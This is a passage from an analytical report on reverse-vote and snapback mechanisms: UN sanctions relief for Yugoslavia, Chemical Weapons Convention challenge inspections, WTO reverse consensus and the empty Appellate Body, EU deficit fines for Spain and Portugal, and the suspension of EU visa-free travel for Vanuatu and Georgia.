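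The relief could begin only after the Secretary-General told the council that the two co-chairmen of the peace conference on the former Yugoslavia, who had a mission in the country, had certified that the border was effectively closed. He then had to report every thirty days on whether they still certified the closure. If he reported at any time that Belgrade was not "effectively implementing" the closure, the suspended measures would return on the fifth working day after his report unless the council decided otherwise. This was a full snapback, and any permanent member could veto a decision to stop it.

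A late certificate would not by itself have ended the relief. But the relief lasted only 100 days at first, and each extension needed nine votes and no veto, so any permanent member could bring the sanctions back by vetoing an extension. No report was required. Zarif later described a rejected plan for Iran that would have worked in much the same way, with six-month periods.

The time limit made it difficult for Belgrade's friends to use a veto. When the council extended the relief in April 1995, Russia and China abstained and the other thirteen members voted in favour, according to the voting record of *Security Council resolution 988 (1995)*. Both countries wanted Belgrade free of sanctions sooner, so they presumably thought the extension offered too little. But a veto would have restored the suspended sanctions, leaving Belgrade worse off. By September Russia was again a co-sponsor, when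 the council met to consider a new report from the co-chairmen.

### The suspension after Dayton

On 21 November 1995 the parties to the Bosnian war initialled a peace agreement in Dayton, Ohio. The next day the council unanimously adopted *Resolution 1022 (1995)*, which suspended the economic sanctions on Yugoslavia indefinitely. With no more extensions to veto, no state could restore the sanctions alone, and an official had to initiate any reimposition.

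Until the parties formally signed the agreement, that official was the Secretary-General. If he reported that Belgrade had failed to sign on the appointed date although the others were ready to, the sanctions would return from the fifth day. The council did not provide for a vote to override this, perhaps because there is little room to dispute whether a government has signed a document.

After the signing, either the High Representative, the civilian who oversaw the agreement, or the commander of the international force could report that Belgrade or the Bosnian Serbs were "failing significantly" to meet their obligations. The suspension would then end on the fifth day after the council received the report, unless the council decided otherwise.

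| Case | Who starts the return | Standard of breach | When the sanctions return | What can stop them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiti, resolutions 861 and 873 | The council, by a vote after the Secretary-General's report | No compliance in good faith | Five days after the vote | A report of full compliance |
| Yugoslavia, resolution 943 | The Secretary-General | Border closure not effective | Fifth working day after the report | A council decision |
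| Yugoslavia, resolution 1022, before signing | The Secretary-General | Failure to sign while the others are ready | Fifth day after the report | Nothing in the text |
| Yugoslavia, resolution 1022, after signing | The High Representative or the military commander | Significant failure to meet obligations | Fifth day after the council receives the report | A council decision |

A failure by the Bosnian Serbs alone would have brought back the sanctions on Belgrade too. This gave Belgrade a strong reason to make them comply, but it could also have punished Belgrade for a failure it had tried to prevent. Under the override clause, the council was to take "the nature of the non-compliance" into account, which provided some protection. In the debate, recorded in the UN Security Council's *3595th Meeting* (1995), Lavrov said that the council might take its own decision depending on who was responsible.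 For example, it could have restored only the measures against the Bosnian Serbs. But that would have required a resolution within five days, and the United States, Britain and France could each have vetoed it.

The standard was also much looser than the one for the border. Monitors can watch a border crossing, but the Dayton agreement covered troop withdrawals, elections, the return of refugees and cooperation with the war crimes tribunal. The council mentioned the tribunal only in the preamble to its resolution. The Czech ambassador, Karel Kovanda, warned against taking this to mean that the tribunal mattered less, and the American ambassador, Madeleine Albright, called cooperation with it essential to carrying out the agreement. The two officials were to make the first judgment on whether sheltering an indicted man amounted to "failing significantly".

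On the same afternoon, the council set the opposite default for the arms embargo on the whole former Yugoslavia. The embargo would end in stages, and its last provisions would lapse after 180 days unless the council decided otherwise (United Nations, 1995). A member that wanted to keep it would have needed nine votes and no veto. Russia, which feared an arms race, abstained on the embargo resolution but co-sponsored the sanctions resolution.

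### A trigger that nobody pulled

Neither the High Representative nor the commander had brought the sanctions back by the time the council ended them on 1 October 1996. The threat of a report had some use. In the summer of 1996 Carl Bildt, the first High Representative, threatened to call for sanctions unless Radovan Karadžić, the Bosnian Serb leader whom the tribunal had indicted, gave up power. Karadžić left office in July. American envoys were also pressing Belgrade for his removal, so it is hard to tell how much the threat contributed.

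Ending the sanctions on Yugoslavia required another council vote, which could be vetoed. Paragraph 4 of resolution 1022 says the council "will terminate" them on the tenth day after Bosnia's first free and fair elections, provided that Bosnian Serb forces had withdrawn as agreed, but paragraph 5 refers to a "subsequent Council decision". The resolution also names nobody to judge whether the elections were free and fair. Bosnians voted on 14 September, and the council acted 17 days later. A longer delay would have had little effect on Belgrade's trade, since the sanctions were already suspended, but it would have prolonged the threat that they could be reimposed.

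China objected to tying the sanctions on one country to elections in another. Its ambassador, Qin Huasun, called the link a bad precedent and asked the council to record China's reservations, though he voted for the resolution.

### Officials and states as holders of a trigger

An official who can trigger the return of sanctions is likely to do so too rarely, because the official must keep working with the parties afterward. The High Representative needed Belgrade and the Bosnian Serbs to cooperate every day, and the commander had soldiers stationed among them. If the sanctions had returned and the parties had stopped cooperating, both officials would have had to manage a failing peace and would have gained little from having been right about the breach. A state is more likely to use a trigger for reasons that have little to do with the breach. When the E3 triggered the Iran snapback, they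 risked Iran's retaliation, but they were also pursuing their own security.

Officials are also open to pressure from the governments that appoint them. The commander's reports had to pass through "the appropriate political authorities", presumably the NATO governments, which could have held a report back. Lavrov complained in the November debate that the council lacked political control over the military operation. In November 1996 the United States vetoed a second term for Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali, whose reports could restore sanctions on both countries. The veto had other causes, but any successor with the same power would know that reappointment depends on the permanent members.

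States can be pressured too, through trade or military threats, and a small state acting alone is probably more vulnerable than an official backed by the UN. The 1995 arrangement reduced the danger slightly by letting either of two people trigger the return of sanctions with a report. Blocking a report on a matter within both their mandates would have required stopping both of them.

The strongest argument for relying on officials is that other governments may find their reports easier to accept. Nobody could have argued that the sender had left the agreement, as thirteen council members did about the United States in 2020, because the right to report belonged to the post. The High Representative and the commander also had staff in Bosnia who could see what was happening. Governments could still have challenged their reports, as they could challenge reports from experts with the power to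 reimpose an AI cap. In 2025, for example, Russia dismissed as unlawful the UN Secretariat's position that the sanctions on Iran had returned.

### Keeping the monitors in place

In 1995, several Security Council members worried that no one might be left to enforce the sanctions if they were reimposed. UN Security Council records show that Albright and Germany's ambassador both asked for the monitoring staff and their offices to stay until the sanctions ended for good. Argentina's ambassador, Emilio Cárdenas, who chaired the sanctions committee, wanted to keep its monitoring capacity, in particular a communications centre in Brussels that helped enforce the embargo.

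They could ask for this because the council had only suspended the sanctions, so the committee still existed and had work to do. Under the Iran deal, the council ended the old resolutions and the committee along with them. When the sanctions came back ten years later, Russia and China could obstruct each step of rebuilding the machinery to enforce them. Keeping monitors for a ban that is not in force costs money and may look like bad faith to the state concerned. But if the sanctions on Yugoslavia had returned, it would have spared the council a second round of votes on who should monitor them.

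Frozen assets were harder to protect, because a restored freeze would not have recovered money Belgrade had already spent. While the sanctions were suspended, governments could release Yugoslav assets unless someone had a claim on them. The United States said it would release nothing until it had checked for claims by the other states that had emerged from Yugoslavia. The aim was to protect those states, but the delay also meant that a restored freeze would have covered more money.

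### The missing opponent

No permanent member defended Haiti's army in 1993, and the unanimous vote for resolution 873 reflects that. Yugoslavia was more complicated. Russia told the council that Belgrade had long since met the conditions for lifting the sanctions permanently, and China said it had never favoured sanctions there. Both still voted for a text that let an official restore the sanctions, and Russia helped sponsor it. They may have found a trigger held by an official easier to accept than one held by the United States. They may also have expected that nobody would use it, because Belgrade was cooperating and most of the relief took effect at once.

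Russia and China never had to decide whether to accept an adverse report on Belgrade. If the suspension had still been in force during the Kosovo crisis of 1998 and 1999, when Russia opposed Western pressure on Belgrade, they might have rejected such a report from the High Representative, as they rejected the E3's notification on Iran in 2025.

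## Inspections, trade retaliation and EU fines that proceed unless a majority objects

Reverse votes also exist outside the Security Council. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, one state can demand an inspection on another's territory, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's governing council votes within 12 hours to stop it. At the World Trade Organization (WTO), rulings in trade disputes take effect unless every member objects, including the winner. In the EU, certain fines on governments with large deficits stand unless a qualified majority of euro countries, based on both the number of states and their population, rejects them before a deadline.

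These rules all make it very hard for an accused state to escape by blocking a vote, but none has worked as its drafters hoped. No state is known to have demanded a challenge inspection. The United States undid much of the WTO rule by keeping the WTO's appeals body empty. When EU law required a fine for Spain and Portugal in 2016, the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed setting it at zero.

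### Challenge inspections

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely visit sites that states have declared. Challenge inspections are meant for sites that a state may be hiding. Any party can request one at any location under another party's control, solely to resolve doubts about compliance, according to *15 C.F.R. § 717.1*, a U.S. federal regulation that applies the convention to American companies. The accused state has no right to refuse.

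IDSA's *Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC* describes the timetable. The accused state receives the request at least 12 hours before the inspectors are due in the country. The convention's Executive Council can cancel the inspection within 12 hours of receiving the request, but only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the convention's scope. Its deliberations must not delay the inspectors.

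Cancelling the inspection takes the votes of 31 of the council's 41 members, because the three-quarters threshold applies to all members, not just those voting. Neither the requesting state nor the accused state may take part in the decision. If both sit on the council, 31 of the other 39 members must vote to cancel, so nine abstentions are enough for the inspection to go ahead. The group of Western states holds ten seats, so an inspection requested by one of them could go ahead with the support of the other nine.

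The override vote therefore does not explain why the procedure has gone unused for almost thirty years, and neither does a lack of accusations. The United States has accused Iran and Russia of breaking the convention, and Cuba has accused the United States of breaking it at the Guantanamo Bay naval base, but none of these disputes led to a request.

The most convincing explanation is that the accuser fears the inspectors will find nothing. The inspected state gets 12 hours' notice and can take up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive to give them access inside the site, so it has up to five days to move equipment and wash down surfaces. It may also cover sensitive items and limit which rooms the inspectors enter. If they find nothing, the accused government can cite their report for years.

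Requesting an inspection also carries other risks for the accuser. The request must set out the suspected violation, and making it persuasive may reveal how the accuser learned of the site. The accused state can respond by demanding an inspection of the accuser's own laboratories. After the inspection, the council reviews whether the accuser abused its right to request one and, if so, whether it should pay some of the costs. That penalty is probably the smallest of these risks, since a government with serious evidence would have little reason to fear a finding of abuse.

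States have also used gentler procedures. After the nerve agent attack in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018, Britain invited the OPCW to identify the poison but did not ask it to inspect a site in Russia. In October 2021, 45 states used another part of Article IX to put written questions to Russia about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and Russia replied with questions of its own.

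Syria was the strongest case for a challenge inspection. On 14 April 2018, a week after a suspected chemical attack in Douma, the United States, Britain and France bombed sites they linked to Syria's chemical weapons. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead, and questions the choice of one target. An OPCW team was already travelling to Syria to investigate the attack, but a challenge inspection could have covered the suspected weapons sites.

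In June 2018 the convention's members instead voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify who was behind chemical attacks in Syria. Two years later its investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian government forces were responsible for several attacks in March 2017. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* notes that the organisation's staff had never formally accused a member of using chemical weapons before. Any of the 82 could have demanded an inspection alone, but they chose to build a large majority for an investigation by officials. They presumably valued a finding that no single government had to defend, and the investigators could study past attacks without a surprise visit to a hidden site.

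No state has ever requested one of these inspections, but the procedure may still have deterred some governments from pursuing chemical weapons, because any other party could send inspectors. That effect can't be measured. Disuse, however, makes the procedure harder to use. If states had requested several inspections a year since 1997, another request would be an irritation, whereas the first ever would be a grave public accusation. This should worry the drafters of AI treaties who have borrowed the procedure.

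### How the WTO reversed consensus

Unlike challenge inspections, the WTO's procedures have been used often. Under the WTO's predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), panels of experts heard trade disputes. Setting up a panel or adopting its report required a consensus of all parties to the agreement, so a losing government could block the ruling against it.

*Arrested norm development* recounts a 1988 debate in which the European Economic Community defended this veto. It conceded that letting a party to a dispute veto the report might seem "illogical", but pointed out that adopting a report also settled what the trade rules would mean in future. A government might accept losing one case but still refuse an obligation it believed it had never agreed to.

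The WTO's founders made its dispute rulings hard to block. Since 1995 all members have met as the Dispute Settlement Body, which adopts rulings under the WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes*. The body normally decides by consensus, but the main steps in a dispute go ahead unless there is a consensus to stop them. A government that has won a case can therefore prevent the ruling from being rejected just by objecting.

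The same text left one important decision under the ordinary rule.

| Step | What happens by default | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up a panel | The panel is set up by the second meeting on the request | A consensus against it |
| Adopting the panel's report | Adoption within 60 days | A consensus against it, or an appeal |
| Adopting the appeal report | Adoption within 30 days | A consensus against it |
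| Permission to retaliate | Permission within 30 days of the deadline for complying | A consensus against it |
| Appointing appeal judges | The seat stays empty | One member's objection |

Retaliation usually means higher tariffs on goods from the country that has not complied. It must match the harm the violation causes. If that country disputes the amount, an arbitrator decides, but the country cannot block the retaliation itself.

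Members used these rules heavily. By the end of June 2003 they had begun 295 disputes, and the Dispute Settlement Body had adopted 89 reports, 77 of which found at least one violation, according to a WTO negotiating paper. The rules also applied to large economies. In October 2019 the members authorised the United States to impose countermeasures on up to $7.5 billion of European trade a year over subsidies to Airbus, a decision the European side could have vetoed under GATT.

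### The empty Appellate Body

Two months later the WTO could no longer hear new appeals. The Appellate Body has seven seats, and three members hear each case. Members serve four-year terms, which the Dispute Settlement Body can renew once. In 2016 the United States blocked the reappointment of a South Korean member, Seung Wha Chang. RFD-TV's *WTO Appeals Paralysis Weakens Global Agricultural Trade Enforcement* dates the US block on all new appointments from 2017. Nobody replaced members as their terms ended. On 10 December 2019 two of the last three left, and the one who remained was too few to hear a case.

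The damage extended to panel reports, because the Understanding bars members from adopting a report until any appeal against it ends. If there is nobody to hear the appeal, it never ends. Trade lawyers call this an appeal "into the void". The losing government has in effect regained its old veto, which it now uses by filing an appeal.

The United States objects mainly to how the Appellate Body interpreted the rules. It says the body created obligations that members had never negotiated, and in October 2026 it said it had identified 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. This resembles the point Europe made in 1988. Under GATT the United States could have blocked a ruling whose reasoning it disputed. After 1995 it could do so only if every other member agreed, including the government that had won, which left appointments as the only decisions where its objection still counted.

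The United States objects to who writes the final ruling but does not seem to oppose the reverse vote itself. USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026) records American support for a decision that let two parties postpone a panel report and keep their right to have it considered later under reverse consensus. Other members shared some of the US criticism. In 2019 David Walker, a New Zealand diplomat, drafted principles to address it, but Washington found them inadequate.

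On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 of the WTO's 166 members, proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the vacancies, and the United States refused again, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The Understanding requires consensus for this decision, so a single member can block it.

The United States has itself appealed to the Appellate Body, which has no members because Washington blocks appointments. In February 2026 a WTO panel ruled against tax credits in the Inflation Reduction Act, an American climate and energy law. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) reports that the United States appealed against that ruling at the same meeting where it blocked appointments for the 95th time.

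### What still works at the WTO

The WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, calls it a "myth" that the system has stopped functioning. Members brought 55 new cases between the breakdown and October 2026, according to The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026). That is about eight a year, down from about 35 a year up to mid-2003. The comparison overstates the damage, because early members brought grievances that had built up under GATT, but it leaves little doubt that governments rely on the system less.

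Losing governments seem to appeal into the void less often than they once did. Lester wrote in *Ending the WTO Dispute Settlement Crisis* that most panel reports were appealed this way. Jorge Castro, the WTO's head of legal affairs, said in Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026) that members had made 25 such appeals by September 2026, but only four in the past year. Many governments now accept a panel's report or settle. China and Türkiye, for example, have asked for more time before the members consider a report on Turkish measures against Chinese electric cars. The option of an appeal presumably affects settlement terms, because a complainant that refuses a poor offer may end up with nothing.

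Some members have created a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, which began in 2020 and under which they agree to take appeals between them to arbitrators. It had 61 members and had resolved two appeals, according to a WTO announcement in EIN Presswire's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. The United States is not a member. Okonjo-Iweala argues that the number of appeals is a poor measure of success because members also promise not to appeal into the void. That is fair, but the arrangement binds only governments that chose to join. The EU went further in 2021 and passed a law that allows it to retaliate when another country blocks a ruling by appealing into the void.

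The procedure survives only in part, as a new dispute shows. On 24 November Brazil requested a panel on American tariffs, and the United States objected, which is enough to block a panel at the first meeting. If Brazil asks again, the panel goes ahead unless Brazil itself joins a consensus against it. But if the panel finds against the tariffs, the United States can appeal, and Brazil may never get a ruling it can enforce.

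The drafters could have avoided this, because they had solved the same problem for panels. If the parties cannot agree on a panel's members within 20 days, either can ask the director-general to choose them. Otherwise, an accused government could escape judgment by rejecting every candidate. The drafters could also have kept each judge in office until a successor arrived. They may have thought a permanent body was safer, since members would fill its seats before anyone knew which cases would come up. Russia and China found a similar gap in the Iran case, where they could not stop sanctions from returning but could leave the committee without experts.

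Governments should arguably keep some control over appointments. Reverse consensus makes rulings almost impossible to reject, even badly reasoned ones. If governments also have no say in choosing judges, a country that objects to a whole line of rulings has no lawful remedy except to leave. A three-quarters vote on appointments would preserve some control without letting one member block them all. With the WTO's current membership, the 132 sponsors of Colombia's proposal would clear that threshold by seven votes.

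### Spain and Portugal's fines

EU governments are supposed to keep their deficits below 3 percent of GDP. If one exceeds that limit, the Council of national ministers gives it a deadline and can eventually impose sanctions. At first the Commission needed a qualified majority in favour of each step. In November 2003 it failed to get one against France and Germany, and both escaped the next stage of the procedure.

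After the debt crisis, a 2011 law reversed the voting rule for fining countries that use the euro. Once the Council finds that a country has not taken effective action, the Commission has 20 days to recommend a fine, normally 0.2 percent of GDP. The fine stands unless the Council rejects or changes it within ten days by a qualified majority, without the vote of the country concerned. *Stability and Growth Pact*, a briefing on the Spanish and Portuguese cases, explains that euro countries also promised in a separate treaty to support the Commission's recommendations at other stages unless a qualified majority opposed them.

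Lawyers disputed whether an ordinary law could do this. The EU treaties provide for a vote to impose fines, and *The Reverse Majority Voting under the ‘Six Pack’* examines whether reversing the voting rule is compatible with them. Seikel (2016) argues that the apparently technical change strengthened the Commission's discretion at the expense of governments. An accused country's allies would now need a large majority to stop a fine, so the Commission could presumably be stricter.

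Spain and Portugal were the first real test of these fines. In 2015 their deficits were 5.1 and 4.4 percent of GDP, according to City A.M.'s *EU Commission refuses to call for fines against Spain and Portugal*. On 12 July 2016 the Council found that neither had taken effective action. The Commission then had to recommend fines, which could have reached about €2 billion for Spain.

The law allowed a fine to be reduced or cancelled because of exceptional economic circumstances or after a reasoned request from the country. The European Commission found no exceptional circumstances in Portugal's case, but Portugal had sent a request on 18 July that cited its earlier spending cuts and reforms and promised to correct the deficit that year. Spain also sent a request, and on 27 July the Commission recommended cancelling both fines.

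The Council could have raised the fines again, but only by a qualified majority, according to Transparency International EU's *Fudging the Eurozone budget rules*. On 8 August the ministers decided to leave the proposal as it was. The reverse vote therefore protected a fine of zero as well as it would have protected one of €2 billion. A few strict governments could not have insisted on a penalty, although they might have blocked the cancellation under a normal vote. The Council of the EU's *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2017/2351* (2016) on "imposing a fine" on Spain left the country with nothing to pay.

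The Local reports that Pierre Moscovici, the commissioner for economic affairs, said even symbolic sanctions "would not have been understood by the public". Britain had voted to leave the EU a month earlier, and Spain had only a caretaker government after two inconclusive elections. The Local also mentions fear of a populist backlash and opposition from France and Italy, which had deficit problems of their own. Germany had pushed for the stricter rules, but its finance minister, Wolfgang Schäuble, reportedly lobbied commissioners to spare Spain.

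Raoul Ruparel, a British policy analyst, wrote that day that it was hard to see the rules as binding any more. The Commission's defenders can reply that the procedure continued with new deadlines and that both countries eventually met the 3 percent limit. Portugal left the procedure in 2017 and Spain in 2019. Economic growth helped them meet the limit, so their compliance doesn't show that the threat of a fine worked, but it suggests that collecting one was unnecessary.

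EUobserver reported before the July decision that, besides the fine, the Commission would have to propose a partial suspension of EU development funds for both countries. In November 2016 the Commission concluded that they had now taken effective action and dropped the suspension too.

### Deficit fines since 2016

No euro country is known to have paid a fine for an excessive deficit. The EU suspended the normal deficit limits from 2020 to 2023 because of the pandemic and its aftermath. In July 2024 the Council opened procedures against seven countries, including France and Italy. A year later it found that Romania, already in the procedure, had not taken effective action, but it could not fine Romania because the country does not use the euro.

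The EU has also fined governments for false statistics under the same 2011 law. The Council, by an ordinary vote, fined Spain about €19 million in 2015 and Austria about €27 million in 2018 for misreported regional accounts. The fines were small, punished past conduct that neither country could correct, and required no judgment about how much austerity voters could bear. Their size and subject seem to have mattered more than the voting rule.

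A 2024 reform reduced deficit fines to at most 0.05 percent of GDP for each six-month period, payable until the country acts. Its drafters evidently hoped that the Commission would be more willing to propose a smaller penalty. Critics of the Iran snapback similarly argued that its penalty was too large for minor breaches. It is too early to judge the reform, because the question of a fine arises only after a government has failed to act.

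### Why some triggers go unused

Governments use the WTO's procedure because a complainant can gain something for itself, such as lower tariffs on its exports. They also bring cases often enough that a new one does little harm to relations. A state that demands a challenge inspection bears the diplomatic consequences alone, while everyone benefits if the inspection exposes a violator.

Inspections can seem less accusatory when they are routine. Under New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, each side could inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. Both did so regularly until the pandemic, since visits under an annual quota didn't imply that anyone was cheating. But those inspections covered declared bases. Visits to secret sites are harder to make routine, because choosing a site implies an accusation.

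A treaty can instead oblige an official to act, as EU law obliged the Commission to recommend a fine. This prevents simple inaction, but the official can still soften the proposal if the law leaves the amount open. Fixing the amount would prevent that, but the official could then avoid a penalty that seemed too harsh by delaying the finding that triggers it. The Commission had already done something similar with Spain in May 2016, when it put off its decision on the deficit until after the Spanish election in June.

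## Visa-free travel to the EU and its suspension

The EU's rules on short visits make a visa requirement hard to lift and somewhat easier to restore, and governments have used them to do both. Citizens of some 60 countries can visit most of the EU without a visa for up to 90 days in any 180. Since 2013 the EU has had a mechanism for suspending that exemption. It has done so for two countries, Vanuatu in 2022 and Georgia in 2026, and has threatened to do so for others.

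### How a country gains visa-free travel

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1806* (2018) has one list of countries whose citizens need a visa and another of countries whose citizens do not. Moving a country to the visa-free list means amending the regulation. The Commission has to propose the change, and the European Parliament and a qualified majority of governments in the Council have to approve it. A qualified majority is 55 percent of the states, representing 65 percent of the population. Ireland has its own visa policy, as EU Law Analysis (2025) notes, so 26 states take part and at least 15 must agree.

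Some countries must first carry out reforms under a "visa liberalisation dialogue" with the Commission. Georgia began its dialogue in 2012, and its citizens could travel without visas from March 2017.

### What one state and fourteen states can do

The EU rewrote the suspension rules in *Regulation (EU) 2025/2441*, which took effect at the end of 2025. Under these rules, any member state can notify the Commission of a problem with an exempt country. The Commission must examine the notification without delay and report the result to the Parliament and the Council. It decides for itself whether a suspension is necessary, so a single state can request one but cannot impose it. In 2019, under the earlier rules, the Netherlands sent a notification about crime linked to Albanian citizens, and the Commission left Albania's exemption in place.

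If a simple majority of states (14) sends notifications, the regulation says that the Commission "shall adopt" a suspension. The procedure then starts automatically, according to EU Monitor, but it includes a vote. The Commission has one month to submit a draft to a committee of the member states, which decides by qualified majority under *Regulation (EU) No 182/2011* (2011).

The Commission must adopt the draft if the committee approves it, and cannot adopt it if the committee rejects it. If there is no qualified majority either way, the Commission cannot adopt the draft yet, but it can take it to an appeal committee. Fourteen states can thus make the Commission put a suspension to a vote, but they may still lose. The 14 smallest participating states have only about an eighth of the population.

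The appeal committee votes by the same majority, but here the Commission may adopt the draft after a deadlock. Opponents can therefore stop a determined Commission only with a qualified majority against the suspension. They fall short if twelve states do not vote against it, or if four or more states with over 35 percent of the population do not. This last stage works much like a reverse vote, except that the Commission can still decide not to go ahead.

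RFE/RL's *EU Set To Suspend Visa Liberalization For Georgian Diplomats This Month* describes the committee's vote as not legally binding but usually respected. The 2011 regulation is stricter, since a rejection on appeal is final. Even in urgent cases, the Commission must consult the committee, but it can do so in writing and count silence as agreement. Any member can stop the written vote by asking for a meeting.

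Restoring the visa requirement for a year usually takes the same majority of governments as lifting it did. Restoring it is easier mainly because the European Parliament has no vote and the process can take only weeks.

### Grounds and numerical tests

An EU state can complain that more of a country's citizens are being refused entry or overstaying, that more are applying for asylum with little success, or that the country is refusing to take people back. It can also cite serious crime, insecure passports, or "hybrid threats", such as a government pushing migrants across a border to cause disruption. The 2025 revision added two grounds that concern the country's own policies: selling citizenship to investors with no real link to the country, and having a visa policy so different from the EU's that it could open a route for irregular migration.

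For migration and crime, the test is normally an increase of more than 30 percent over two to twelve months, compared with the same period a year earlier. Suppose 1,000 citizens of an exempt country applied for asylum in a member state in the first half of one year and 1,350 did so in the first half of the next. The increase is 35 percent, so the state can send a notification if fewer than 20 percent of such applications succeed. That increase would not have met the earlier threshold, which TravelMole gives as 50 percent. The Commission can apply a different threshold in a particular case if it explains why.

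Only the Commission can start a suspension on the grounds that a country has broken the promises it made in its visa dialogue, or that relations have deteriorated over matters such as serious human rights violations. The drafters reasoned that a break in relations affects the whole EU. The rule also prevents one government from using the procedure to pursue its own quarrel, although it could still ask the Commission to act.

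### Time limits and objections

| Step | Who decides | How long it lasts | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First suspension | The Commission, after the committee votes | 12 months | Failure to win a qualified majority, or a qualified majority against it on appeal |
| Extension | The Commission | 24 months | An objection by the Parliament or the Council within two months |
| Second extension, while a law to remove the country is pending | The Commission | Up to 24 months | An objection by the Parliament or the Council within two months |
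| Permanent removal from the list | The Parliament and the Council, on a Commission proposal | No end date | A vote against it in either body |

A first suspension lapses after a year unless the Commission extends it. The extension then takes effect unless the Council objects by a qualified majority or the Parliament objects by a majority of all its members. When the extensions run out, visa-free travel returns unless the EU has passed a law to remove the country from the list, which takes the same votes as adding it did. The rules therefore make it easier to restore the visa requirement for up to five years, but no easier to restore it permanently.

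The Commission must also end a suspension early if the country fixes the problem. In the first year this takes another committee vote, so if too few governments agree, a country that has done what the EU asked could in principle have to wait until the suspension expires.

### Did the mechanism make governments readier to lift visas?

Serbia, Montenegro and what is now North Macedonia gained visa-free travel to the EU in December 2009. Asylum applications from Serbia and North Macedonia then rose sharply, though member states rejected most of them. In response, the Commission proposed a mechanism in 2011 for suspending visa exemptions in an emergency. The EU adopted it in December 2013 and added Moldova and a group of Caribbean and Pacific countries to the visa-free list the following spring.

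The best evidence that easier suspension made governments more willing to grant visa-free travel comes from Georgia. In October 2016 the Council agreed to visa-free travel for Georgians but wanted it to take effect only together with a stronger suspension mechanism. The two laws were published in the same issue of the EU's *Official Journal* on 8 March 2017 and took effect together. Ukraine's exemption followed in May. At least some governments evidently wanted an easier way to reimpose visa requirements before they would agree to lift them, which fits the argument that members are readier to lift a restriction when they can easily restore it.

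That does not prove they would otherwise have refused, since the EU had lifted visa requirements for five Balkan countries before the mechanism existed. In the Commission's view, Kosovo had met the EU's conditions by 2018, but France and the Netherlands remained unconvinced, and Kosovars had to wait until January 2024 even though the mechanism was available throughout. The mechanism probably helped more with governments that worried a waiver might go wrong than with those that did not want one at all.

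The EU has since loosened the mechanism for other reasons. The Commission's 2023 proposal, summarised by Parltrack, cited irregular migration and threats to security.

### Vanuatu and Georgia

The mechanism went unused for eight years, until it was applied to Vanuatu, a Pacific state that sold citizenship to investors. The rules at the time did not mention such schemes, so the Commission relied on the risk to security as grounds for suspension. From 4 May 2022, the suspension covered passports issued since 25 May 2015, when the schemes had begun to produce them in large numbers. In February 2023, it widened to all of Vanuatu's citizens.

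The old rules allowed the EU to suspend visa-free travel for nine months, then another 18, then another six if the Commission had proposed permanent removal. The EU used all 33 months for Vanuatu. The Commission adopted the final extension in May 2024, according to Eurlexa. The law that removed Vanuatu from the visa-free list took effect on 3 February 2025, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2025/11* (2025), just as the temporary suspension was running out.

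Georgia was the first country suspended under the revised rules. In November 2024, its ruling party halted talks on joining the EU, and police used violence and mass arrests against the protests that followed. The EU first suspended part of a separate agreement with Georgia in January 2025, so that diplomats would need visas, but it left each member state to apply the change, and 19 of the 27 did. JAMnews' *The EU will suspend visa-free travel for some Georgian passport holders* reports that a Commission spokesperson, Markus Lammert, later called the measure "more of a recommendation".

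Lammert announced the new procedure on 21 January 2026. The member states gave a positive opinion in February, according to Europalov, a Norwegian site that tracks EU law. On 6 March, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/496* (2026) suspended the exemption for holders of Georgian diplomatic, service and official passports. Georgia had spent almost five years gaining visa-free travel, and the Commission suspended it for officials about six weeks after Lammert's announcement. Switzerland, which is not an EU member but shares the EU's visa list, applied the change from 3 April, according to SEM, its migration office.

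The suspension has had no obvious effect on the Georgian government. Commission and Georgian officials met on 11 June for the "enhanced dialogue" that the rules require, as announced in The Messenger's *European Commission to Hold June 11 Meeting With Georgian Officials* (2026). By December the Commission was preparing to extend the suspension for another 24 months, according to Euronews' *EU to extend visa restrictions on Georgian officials until 2029* (2026). It is supposed to adopt the extension by 6 January 2027, two months before the first suspension expires, which leaves the Parliament and the Council just enough time to object.

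### Starting with officials

The sanctions on Iran could only return all together, whereas a visa suspension must begin with certain categories of people unless the matter is urgent. The Commission can define these categories by type of passport and other criteria. In disputes over human rights or relations with the EU, the suspension should start with people in positions of responsibility, such as ministers and members of parliament, to spare the rest of the population.

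But the first step may be too weak. RFE/RL calls the suspension largely symbolic because Georgian officials also hold ordinary passports. The Commission responded to this problem by warning that officials who cross the border on personal passports could face an entry ban, according to AP's *EU suspends visa-free travel for Georgian diplomats and officials over democratic backsliding* (2026). It has also left open the option of requiring visas from all Georgians. However, few governments wanted this when RFE/RL reported on it, and it would affect many of the people whose protests the EU supports.

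For most other grounds, an extension after the first year must cover all the country's citizens. This makes the threat stronger, but a government that would accept another year of limited measures has to choose between suspending visa-free travel for everyone and letting the suspension lapse.

### Threats against five Caribbean states

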